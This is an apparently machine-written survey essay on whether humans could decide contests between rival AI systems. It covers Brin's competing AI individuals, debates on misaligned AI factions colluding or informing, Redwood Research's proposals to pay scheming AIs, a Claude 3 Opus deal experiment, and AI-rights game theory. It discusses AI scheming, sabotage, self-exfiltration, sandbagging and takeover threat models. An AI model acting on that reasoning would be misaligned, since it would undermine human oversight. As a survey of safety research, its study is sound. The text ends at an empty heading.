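# Humans as kingmakers courted by competing AI systems

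## What it would mean for humans to be kingmakers among AI systems

A kingmaker is a party that cannot win a contest itself but whose support decides which rival wins. English speakers first applied the word to Richard Neville, the fifteenth-century Earl of Warwick, who deposed Henry VI to make way for Edward IV, then turned against Edward and restored Henry. Political scientists now use it for a small party whose votes decide who governs in a hung parliament, or for a middling state whose support can decide a contest between two great powers. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether humanity as a whole could end up in a similar position, weaker than the most capable AI systems but able to settle a contest between them.

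A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, imagines a conflict between two artificial superintelligences, systems so capable that people could neither control nor defeat them. People could still side with one, and their contribution might decide which of them won. The commenter also observes that having more such systems, as in a "multipolar" world with several powerful AIs, raises both the chance that at least one is on humanity's side and the chance that at least one is badly hostile. People's choice of which system to back could therefore matter a great deal.

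People could be kingmakers even if they were much weaker than the competing AI systems, but only if the contest were close. Suppose one system has a strength of 10, its rival has a strength of 9, and people can add 2. People alone threaten neither system, but with their help the weaker one wins by 11 to 10. If the rival's strength were 5, the same help would not change the outcome. A party is pivotal if it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, as people do in the first case.

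Kingmaking also requires a contest between AI systems. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft philosophy paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether there will be one using three lengths of time: how long the leading system needs to prepare an attack (AT), how long the next one needs to prepare a defence (DT), and how far the second lags behind the first (LT). In their simplest model, one system ends up alone if AT < LT + DT. If the lag is short and defences are quick, several systems survive, and people can choose between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people might then keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics, even if most of the surviving systems did not share human goals.

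### Leverage and legitimacy

People's leverage over an AI system is what the system would lose if they withheld their support or gave it to a competitor. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person or group, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. He equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A (P<sub>AB</sub> = D<sub>BA</sub>). That dependence rises the more B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as B finds other ways to reach them.

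Here, people are in the place of A and an AI system is in the place of B. A system at war with its equal might care enormously about the few technicians who can keep its power station running, until it has robots that can do the job. The war also makes a refusal more harmful than one from an ordinary supplier, because a kingmaker can give the enemy the supplies it withholds from the buyer. When the two sides are closely matched, the buyer may then lose everything.

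In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic study of bargaining between humanity and AI, Mohseni (2026) argues that people's leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what they supply and from the harm they can do to it if bargaining fails. That harm matters only in proportion to what the AI can produce, so a threat of fixed size gives people less leverage as the AI grows. Mohseni also shows that humanity's leverage may not extend to separate groups of people. If a system can get the same help from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Emerson's remedy for a weak party in this position is to form a coalition that closes off the stronger party's alternatives, which would be very hard for humanity as a whole to organise.

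People can also confer legitimacy, the general acceptance that someone has the right to hold power, which leads others to comply without force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this descriptive sense, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, from a normative one. A regime is legitimate in Weber's sense if its subjects believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in the ruler or trust in the law, and legitimate in the normative sense only if its power meets some standard of justification. A contender that wants people to obey without force needs only their belief in its legitimacy, which it could earn or gain by deception.

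### Whose goals are in conflict

Rival AI systems are AI systems, or organisations that such systems largely run, whose goals conflict enough that one's gain is another's loss. Saying that a system "wants" something is shorthand for how it reliably behaves; Mohseni uses such language this way, without making any claim about inner states. The phrase "rival AI systems" still covers three quite different situations.

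In the familiar case, the competing AI systems are companies' products, and a public that acts as kingmaker is choosing between the companies. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini compete for many of the same customers, but the gains and losses fall to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This competition doesn't require the chatbots to have goals of their own. Mohseni notes that when AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is the people who control it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else.

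AI agents that act for their owners inherit their owners' conflicts. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a personal AI that constantly searches the web for useful deals and negotiates the terms, mostly with other people's agents. Governments and political campaigns could use agents too. An owner already has influence over such an agent, but the agent may need to win over anyone else, and it can treat those people badly while obeying its owner perfectly.

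Autonomous systems with goals of their own, such as the commenter's two superintelligences, may exist in the future. Such a system would have no owner whom people could sue or vote out, so people would have to deal with the system itself. The boundary between owned and autonomous systems is not sharp, since an agent that drifts from its owner's instructions may become autonomous without anyone noticing.

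What each could want from people differs accordingly:

| What people can supply | AI companies' products | Agents acting for owners | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Subscriptions and investment | Better terms for the owner | Funds for computing power and hired help |
| Work | Engineering, research, testing | Tasks the agent cannot do | Upkeep of chips, power plants and networks |
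| Data | Conversations, documents, feedback | The other side's preferences | Knowledge of places it cannot observe |
| Legal permission | Licences and favourable rules | Contracts that courts will enforce | Permission to operate, own or trade |
| Votes | Support for friendly lawmakers | Support for an owner who seeks office | Support for governments that would leave it running |
| Physical help | Construction of data centres | Deliveries, inspections, meetings in person | Protection of its hardware, or sabotage of a rival's |
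| Information about a rival | Complaints and comparisons | The lowest price a counterpart would take | A rival's location, plans and weak points |

Some of this would be much easier to replace than the rest. A machine could guard a building but could not grant a court's permission, which has value only while courts still have authority.

### Different goals, the same needs

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those of the people it should serve. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) points out that some authors define misalignment by a system's goals and others by its behaviour, and that the usual definitions include very mild cases. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The arguments about kingmaking concern something much worse, such as a system that sees little wrong with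 people losing control of their future.

Two misaligned systems can have very different goals and still pursue the same intermediate aims. Suppose one exists to calculate digits of pi, an example from *Institutional AI* (2026), and the other to cure a disease by any means. Both make faster progress with more chips, the chips need electricity, and neither system reaches its goal if somebody switches it off or rewrites its instructions. So both have reason to acquire computing power and energy and to protect themselves from interference. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In Nick Bostrom's standard statement, certain intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

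Much of the rivalry would come from these shared needs. Computing pi and advancing medicine are compatible goals, but systems pursuing them could need the same power station. This reasoning does not make people's welfare a shared need, and people occupy land and use energy that both systems could put to other purposes. Rivalry protects people only if it gives at least one rival a reason to protect them. Both rivals would also want to stop people from being able to switch them off, and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such systems could strike deals with one another. Open hostility between them would be dangerous too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge several systems safer than one, but warn that humanity could become a civilian casualty of a long conflict.

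Philosophers disagree about how hard such systems would push for power. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure to escape, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system with several values might similarly hold back, and Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the strongest claim.

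Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts how much it predicts, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. Tarsney adds that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the commenter's scenario well, since the winner may face nobody able to restrain it. A scramble for chips and electricity requires only the modest version of the thesis, while the fear that the winner would then push its human allies aside requires something closer to the strong version.

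### Courtship, good treatment and influence

Rival AI systems court people when they make offers or appeals to win their support. People are treated well when they are safe and keep enough to live well. They have influence when their choices change what happens, even if a powerful system would prefer otherwise. One test of influence is whether the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something else.

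These are easy to confuse, but one can occur without another. A contender can court people lavishly, take their help and break its promises once it wins. People can also fare tolerably with very little say. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models misaligned superintelligences that are too strong for people to punish but must compete for what people produce. Each system limits how much it steals because people can move to another, and driving them away would lose it future income. The ability to leave gives people this protection, but no say over what the systems do with the rest of the world. People can also have influence without being treated well, for example if they decide the outcome of a war that ruins them.

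Mohseni distinguishes between resources and control. Satisfying people who care only about consumption may take few resources, and a system with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. Letting people correct the system is harder to reconcile with its interests, because every correction may leave the system less able to achieve its own goal. An AI could therefore provide for people's consumption but refuse to be corrected, and humanity would then live rather like a domesticated species, on the AI's terms.

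In its simplest form, the kingmaker idea is that people influence only which AI system wins. If both contenders intend to do the same things afterwards, people decide the contest but change nothing else, like voters choosing between two candidates with the same programme. To get more, people must secure terms in exchange for their support or back a contender that already cares about them.

### Where the views part

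Hopes and fears about this position depend partly on whether the AI systems will remain rivals and whether people will remain useful to them. If two systems can agree on how to split the chips and the energy, people have no contest to decide. Mohseni argues that competition among AI systems raises the human share only while those systems need something from people, and writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, expect that need to fade. Others hope that usefulness will not matter much, because AI systems would respect human property for reasons of their own.

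Even useful people with a real choice have to judge what the rival systems offer them. The systems may understand both the offers and the people far better than the people do, and a system that can make a bad offer look good doesn't need to make a good one to win their support.

The winner might also break its word. Mohseni borrows a principle from the theory of conflict: a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. People would need to secure a credible commitment while the contest was still open, meaning a promise they could rely on because the winner would be unable to break it or would lose too much by doing so.

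## The case that rival AI systems would seek human allies

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks people could handle AI systems far cleverer than themselves by making the systems compete and rewarding those that expose the others' misdeeds. Similarly, a client who cannot follow a lawyer's argument can hire another lawyer to attack it. Other writers argue that even systems with no fondness for people might inform on one another if people offered them enough in return. Both arguments are mainly about autonomous systems, but people could begin acting on these arguments while companies still own the systems.

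### Brin's accountable individuals

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin complained that nearly everyone imagines AI in one of three forms: a corporation's slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single ruler like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Brin thinks none of these allows real rivalry between AI systems, and wants many separate AI individuals instead, each responsible for its actions. Brin's WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* proposes that each should have a registered name, a physical "home" for the core of its program, and roughly the same competitive strength as the others.

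Identity comes first because rewards and penalties need a recipient. If programs can copy themselves under new names, nobody can hold one to account for fraud, and one that exposes fraud cannot build a reputation for honesty. Equal strength matters because a system much more powerful than the rest could ignore whatever they found out about it.

Brin's next condition is that AI systems should be rewarded for exposing their rivals' faults. The reward could be memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world. People can grant or withhold these for as long as they control the data centres and power stations. If that control lasted for decades, so would AI systems' reason to stay on good terms with people. People also wouldn't have to detect every fraud themselves, as long as a rival system could detect it and explain it to them for the reward.

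Systems that become more capable while treating people well would also earn the right to reproduce. Brin would have them split into smaller systems so that none outgrows the competition, but admits that this part could be tricky. A successful system would have to accept being broken up when it was most able to refuse.

Competition among AI systems needs fair rules, and Brin agreed completely when a reader of his blog remarked that competitive games require rules and referees. Markets, democracy, science, courts and sport all use regulated rivalry to correct errors. Brin (2026), in an essay for a study of human resilience, called such competition the only method that has ever tamed human predators. These systems have a long record of success, but their players and referees were all human, so a judge who understands a case less well than either lawyer can still follow most of it. Brin accepts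 that some AI systems will cheat, perhaps in ways no person could foresee, and replies that parents must eventually trust their children.

Brin developed the idea in his book *AIlien Minds*, published in March 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote a summary that Brin judged accurate and posted as *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026). The summary describes "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courtrooms and scientific peer review, in which opponents would test AI systems and proposals for governing them. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin also called for a unique digital licence for every AI agent and for "white hat" AI systems that would fight harmful ones on people's behalf.

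By May, Brin was arguing against tighter confinement. Brin (2026), in *AIlien Minds*, an online update to the book, warns that chaining or isolating AI systems gives them a reason to escape, and that those that eventually do will be the ancestors of all later ones. Brin would rather give AI systems positive reasons to become identifiable individuals. A reader, Duncan Cairncross, asked what "individual" would mean for an AI that doesn't have its own hardware the way a person has a brain. Brin's rough answer is the registered home, but somebody would still have to check that the program stayed there.

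In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) expects that AI systems could easily divide themselves into independent units but might struggle to keep those units separate enough to compete sincerely. The May update mentions language models that passed behavioural traits to newer models through hidden signals in training data. Brin treats this as evolution at work, but it is also a problem for the scheme, because two systems with different registered names could have much the same goals.

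Brin hopes that powerful AI systems would maintain real competition because they could see its benefits. Open, competitive societies have created far more wealth and knowledge than rigid hierarchies, and Brin suggests that the apparent absence of alien civilisations might make AI rulers wonder whether hierarchy leads to stagnation everywhere. They might then preserve a variety of AI systems that check one another, and include people as far as people could keep up. This argument is much more speculative than the proposal to pay informers. It also gives people a place only if the AI systems think people contribute something, and other AI systems might contribute it better.

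### Why one informer could be enough

Brin's scheme requires a whole society of watchful rivals, but an argument Tom Davidson made in July 2025 requires only one defector. Davidson, a researcher who had forecast a fast but continuous rise in AI abilities, was commenting on Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario that can end with misaligned AI systems taking over the world and killing its people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had replied that people could defend themselves better than the scenario allowed.

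Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that even if several companies supplied AI to the armed forces, systems with separate histories could all turn out misaligned and might then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with a group of people. A single misaligned faction that teamed up with people could inform on all the others.

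A conspiracy among AI systems therefore fails if even one member informs on it to humans. If each faction independently has a 90% chance of staying loyal, three factions will all stay loyal about 73% of the time, and ten factions about 35% of the time. One guess, in a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post that drew on conversations with Kokotajlo, is that three to ten companies might be able to train the largest models, and that all the copies of one company's model might act as a single faction. Millions of AI agents could then amount to only a handful of possible informers. Those factions' choices might also be correlated because, as Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, even hundreds of companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data.

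People can also make offers openly, while AI systems conspiring with one another have to communicate in secret. Finnveden thought the systems would probably find some way to do so. Davidson agreed, but replied that this would at best let them communicate with one another as well as they already could with people.

Davidson also argued that AI systems have more reason to trust people's promises than one another's. People can pay through legal institutions that they are already committed to upholding. AI systems planning a takeover cannot use those institutions, and since their plan consists of breaking the law and lying to people, each has grounds to doubt the others' promises. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning, having undermined the rule of law that might have protected them. The comparison is a good one, but present law offers an AI informer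 less than it offers a human one, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue anybody who fails to pay it.

Finally, the payment might be small. Many people would give up a great deal for their first million dollars but very little for their hundredth, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal returns. An AI system with similar wants might accept a tiny share of the world's future wealth, since it would gain little from the extra wealth it could get by joining a takeover.

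In this argument, the informer is the kingmaker in a contest between people and the other AI systems, so people have to court it. They have leverage over it if they can offer something the conspirators cannot, such as a payment that doesn't depend on a successful coup.

History gives some reason to hope that rival AI systems would seek human allies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the French fought alongside Native American allies against the British in the French and Indian War. But European powers could also agree among themselves to exclude Native people. And when local rulers invited one European power into a dispute, their opponents invited another, until after enough such bargains Europeans controlled the whole country.

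### Objections and concessions

Finnveden favoured offering deals to AI systems but did not think the deals would reliably prevent a takeover, particularly by widely deployed systems that were much smarter than people and always sought more resources. A modest offer would not satisfy such a system. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly promise it a large percentage of all future resources, and added that doing so would itself be a serious loss.

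Another commenter, GideonF, had suggested a similar bargain. If three misaligned AI systems planned to divide the future equally, one might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for 80% of the future. Finnveden agreed that collusion among the AI systems was not certain, but thought people were unlikely to make such an offer. Even assuming that large offers would prevent a takeover, Finnveden put the chance of people making them below 50%.

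Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while people might not. But humanity as a whole wouldn't have to agree, since a few people could fund a payment. Finnveden replied that without a government's help, a few people could hardly give an AI legal rights that others would never reverse, or any means of enforcing the bargain. But a system with modest wants might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet". Finnveden had never disputed that such systems would be cheap to pay, and had specified systems that want a lot of resources for that reason.

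The harder problem is knowing which AI systems to believe. Finnveden argued that at some level of AI ability, people would probably be unable to judge which factions were misaligned, or which technical proposals would really leave people in charge. They might be unable to check some of the relevant facts, and some arguments might be too complicated for anyone to find the flaw. Hearing from a rival AI would be little help if people could not follow either side's argument.

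Davidson thought some evidence would be simple enough for an informer to explain. An informer might show that another system had tried to copy itself out of its company's computers, or had known the right answer in an experiment and withheld it. But Davidson conceded that careful conspirators might choose only plans too complicated to explain. They would then have to give up simpler plans, so the threat of exposure would restrict them even if nobody informed.

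The scheme could also fail if every AI system accused the others and demanded a reward. Some accusers might be honest, some guilty, and some both. People might reward the wrong one, shut down the only system willing to help, or do nothing while they argued. An honest faction that expected this confusion would have less reason to come forward.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, rejected any deal with a superintelligence because people could neither check nor enforce its promises. On this view, it would betray them once they stopped being useful, and any tools it gave them for checking its good faith would contain hidden flaws. This is a strong objection to relying on the informer for long-term protection, but a weaker one to trading for information that people can verify and act on at once, because that information stays useful even if the informer later betrays them.

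Kokotajlo worried mainly that no suitable rival might be left to turn to. The leading company could merge with its competitors or drive them out of business, and even a six-month lead might be too much for the others to overcome. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but still thought it unlikely that one of them would have a trustworthy AI, because the extra work of making it trustworthy would probably take more than three months. Davidson considered a six-month delay tolerable, since building large-scale physical infrastructure would take years, and saw this as a reason not to merge the companies' efforts into one project.

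Kokotajlo invited Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how people might win this way, as he had already invited Buterin to do. Finnveden said a story in which people did make deals might make the outcome feel more likely. The request was fair. Davidson had shown why an AI might prefer a human offer, but to write a scenario he would have to specify who makes the offer, when, and with what authority.

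### Proposals to pay AI systems that cooperate

Several writers have tried to work out what such an offer would look like. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a "model amnesty", under which a company or government rewards any misaligned AI that turns itself in. A system that wanted paperclips might get a million of them, and one that wanted to enjoy itself might get a data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then ask the surrendered AI what it wanted, look for where its training had gone wrong, and withdraw other copies of the same model. Kokotajlo worried most that people would break the bargain, especially if the public panicked about a misaligned AI running in a data centre.

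The fullest published plan is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris. A schemer is a misaligned AI that secretly works against its developers. The proposal focuses on schemers with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, themselves or through a successor. In exchange for payment, such a schemer might admit its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report security weaknesses or give honest advice about later models.

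An early scheming AI can expect a more capable model to replace it soon. It could help that successor take power and hope for a reward, but the successor doesn't exist yet, so it can't agree to anything, and its goals may be quite different. Humans can negotiate now, which Redwood Research considers a massive advantage over the later AI. This supports Davidson's argument in one important situation, but not when two powerful AI systems exist at the same time and can talk to each other.

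The company would pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The trustees could sign contracts on the AI's behalf, and would keep most of the money invested until people could better judge whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then direct the money to any harmless purpose. An AI with a claim on this fund would also have a stake in people remaining in control, since it could lose the money if they were overthrown.

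*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* sets out the AI's choice as a formula. Let C be the value to the system of the payment people promise, and T the value to it of an AI takeover. Let p be the probability that people win even if the system works against them, and q the amount by which its cooperation would raise that probability. If people win and pay it nothing, it gets zero. It should then cooperate if

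C × p > (T − C) × q

Suppose T is 100, C is 20, people would win 80% of the time without the system's help, and its help adds one percentage point. The left side is 16 and the right side is 0.8, so the system should cooperate. If people would instead win half the time without its help and always with it, p and q are both 0.5, and C must be more than 50. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* reaches the same result for an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. People would have to offer that AI more than half of the universe. But if a trillion dollars would satisfy the system completely, C equals T, the right side is zero, and any chance of being paid is enough.

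Other AI systems may also make offers. If they promise the system an extra reward worth R for helping them win, the right side grows by R × (1 − p). With the numbers in the first example, people's offer of 20 beats any rival offer below 76. If people's chance of winning without the system falls from 80% to 20%, the same offer beats only rival offers below 4. Human promises lose much of their value as people look more likely to lose, which gives them a strong reason to make their offers early.

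The bidding would have limits. People should not give up more than 1% of the future to a system that can improve their chances by only one percentage point, and if a system asks too much, the other bidders may settle with each other instead. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* predicts that AI systems of about human ability will find it easier to partner with people than with each other. It is much less hopeful about more capable systems, which may be able to communicate secretly and make binding commitments in ways that people cannot. The opposing view relies on this advantage.

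One experiment tested a small version of such an offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave an older model, Claude 3 Opus, the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, an objection could bring a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish did. This suggests an AI may use an honest alternative if it has one. The result is weaker evidence that payment works, and it doesn't show what a system would do if powerful AI allies were offering it more.

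An AI may also suspect that the offer is a trick. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to fool AI systems into revealing misalignment, and researchers often put models in invented situations without telling them. Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies attach a credible "honest" label to real offers and compensate AI systems they deceive in safety tests.

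Rewarding AIs for confessing could encourage misconduct. Transformer describes a hypothetical AI that schemes so that it can sell evidence of its schemes at $5,000 apiece. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying for the overall reduction in danger, so that a system would earn nothing by creating a threat and then removing it. This removes the incentive only if people can eventually find out who created the threat.

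Forethought suggests that companies train AI systems to have diminishing returns to money and computing power, so that modest payments satisfy them. A misaligned system's training has already failed in some respect, so its developers could not be sure that this part had worked. Such a preference might still be easier to instil than a full set of human values. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes identifying the wants that are easy to meet and meeting them, so that the system has no reason to misbehave to get what it wants.

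Long-term promises are the weakest part of most of these plans. One commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warned that no AI company can be sure it will still be able to compensate an old model far in the future, and that rash promises might damage people's credibility. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. Such deals would suit an informer with one valuable secret better than a system that wanted a permanent share of the future.

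### What the case assumes

For rival AI systems to seek human allies, and for the alliance to protect people, most or all of the following would have to be true:

- Several AI factions have comparable strength, and their goals differ enough that one might break ranks when the others do not.
- People control something that at least one faction wants, and offer it before the factions can win without human help.
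- That faction either has modest wants or expects people to offer more than its rivals would.
- It thinks people have a reasonable chance of winning, and trusts them to pay afterwards.
- People can distinguish an honest informer from one that is framing its competitors, and can act on the evidence in time.
- The informer does not become the next threat once its rivals are gone.

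## The case that AI systems would respect human property without needing human help

Paying people to inform protects them only while they have something to report. Most people are safe because the law protects them and even their stronger neighbours gain from living under it. A shopkeeper, for example, doesn't have to hold the balance of power to keep a shop. Some writers expect autonomous AI systems to leave human property alone for similar reasons, whether or not people could decide a contest between those systems. Versions of this view differ in what they require of people, from doing work that AI systems will pay for to doing nothing at all.

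### Trading instead of striking first

Under present law, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete it, retrain it or take everything it earns. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) that this makes violence likely. The owner of a misaligned system has good reason to replace it with one that serves the owner better, and a capable system could foresee this and try to prevent it. Because police and soldiers would support the owner, the system would have to treat other people as threats too.

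Salib and Goldstein treat people as one player and AI systems as another, so their argument doesn't require AI systems to be rivals. Each player can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or can ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

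The order of the numbers matters more than their size. War destroys some of what both sides want, but a successful attacker takes the rest, and attacking is better than waiting for an attack. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

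Threats of punishment would not help, because the AI already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the model, people make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, more than it would get from a war, and they keep 3,500. This arrangement is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI enough to keep it obedient and still have the 3,000 they would get from mutual peace. They would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they would give something up by honouring it.

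No court could enforce the obvious remedy, a contract in which both sides promise not to attack. If the AI broke its promise and won, there would be no court to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it, and if people broke theirs and destroyed the AI, the only party with a claim would be gone.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time and make a similar deal the next day. If both sides honour a trade, each gets a payoff of 3. Without a court, a buyer who took the goods and didn't pay would get 5 and the seller nothing. A court would cut the cheat's payoff to 2, so both sides would do better by keeping their word.

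A successful attack gains 5,000 but can happen only once, while each trade earns each side 3 and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. Because each bargain is small, a court can enforce it.

This calculation values a distant trade as highly as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just mean more were needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per trade. The same limit applies to the risk that trade will end. If there is more than a 0.06% chance after each trade that the AI will have no further use for people, it does better by attacking. Billions of small, frequent trades might meet this condition,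 but a few large ones would not.

Even when both sides would gain from trade, war can be a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems safely, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence, such as Indian cities where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims has gone along with less religious conflict. But the two groups remained useful to each other, and neither was rapidly becoming more capable than the other, which may not be true of people and AI systems.

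### How powerful the AI may be

The model is meant for AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating people but would risk a great deal by trying. People can switch off much weaker systems. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about much stronger systems, which could win while losing almost nothing and might need nothing from people.

An AI of moderate power might use its earnings to become much stronger. Salib and Goldstein would forbid it from improving itself without human oversight, buying weapons or investing in political influence, and they would not give it a general right to privacy or to copy itself. They point out that a court can fine an AI that owns property, while an AI with no property and no future has nothing to lose. They also suggest building a system that could cripple advanced chip production if AI systems attacked, since this would probably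 hurt AI systems more than people. All these safeguards work only if people can keep enforcing rules on AI systems that are improving quickly.

Peace could also last while people's share of the world shrank. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 94% from fighting, so it should reject any peaceful division that leaves people more than about 6%.

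### What people could earn

People could sell AI systems their land or chips, but only once. After that, Salib and Goldstein's peace depends on human labour, and AI systems may eventually do every job better than people. Comparative advantage is the standard economic reason to think that trade could continue anyway. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less than Alice by doing the job.

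An AI could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers better than any person, but controlling a repair robot would use computing time it could spend finding primes. It might prefer to hire a person and offer in return something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula.

Even so, the person might not earn a living. Suppose an hour of AI time costs $1 and does as much as 20 hours of human work. Nobody would pay a person more than 5 cents an hour, because an AI could do the same work for that price. The limit is the price of an hour of AI time divided by the number of human hours it replaces. If chips were so scarce and useful that an hour of AI time cost $400 and still replaced 20 hours of work, a person could earn up to $20 an hour. Better AI could raise or lower wages, since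 it might make computing time more valuable but would also replace more human work per hour and could help make chips cheaper.

The outcome also depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips loses little by keeping people fed. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI constrained mainly by energy would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would remove that constraint by building fusion reactors.

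Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that it is better than robbery. If a family's work is worth $100 a year to an AI and their land is worth $10,000 a year as the site of a data centre, the AI gains more by taking the land than by trading for the work, unless the theft is costly or the family will sell.

A reader of *ai rights for human safety*, an online post about the article, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply mentioned "cost disease", the tendency of industries that improve slowly to take up a growing share of spending. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufacturing's share of the economy shrank. If people kept some jobs that AI could not make much cheaper, those jobs might make up a large share of income. But this helps only if such jobs exist and AI systems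 or wealthy people want to pay for them.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Sceptics of trade with AI often point out that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks they misunderstand the reason, which is that people have no way to tell ants what to do or to promise them payment. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls or carrying glue into cracks. Grace guesses that a million ants would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, far less than a human cleaner charges. People couldn't force ants to do this work, because they can only kill them and take their crumbs.

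AI systems and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle would not exist. An AI might have many ideas that no person could follow, but Grace points out that useful bargains can be very simple. If ants could understand that leaving a kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. Similarly, an AI might use fewer resources by paying people to move than by fighting them.

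The comparison is also less comforting because ants can do things that people can't, while Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Grace's argument shows that great power doesn't by itself make trade pointless, but an offer to move out of the way is valuable only while removing people by force costs more than paying them.

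Filan, in episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, suggested that even if people can talk to AI systems, the systems might cooperate in ways as far beyond people as a joint-stock company is beyond an ant, and might find it too laborious to include them. His guest was Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take his stall. He argued that people can take part in the simpler kinds of trade and leave the rest to others, provided that everyone started out under the same system of property. The reply is fair, but police and courts that Amazon doesn't run also protect the ice-cream seller.

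### People as retirees

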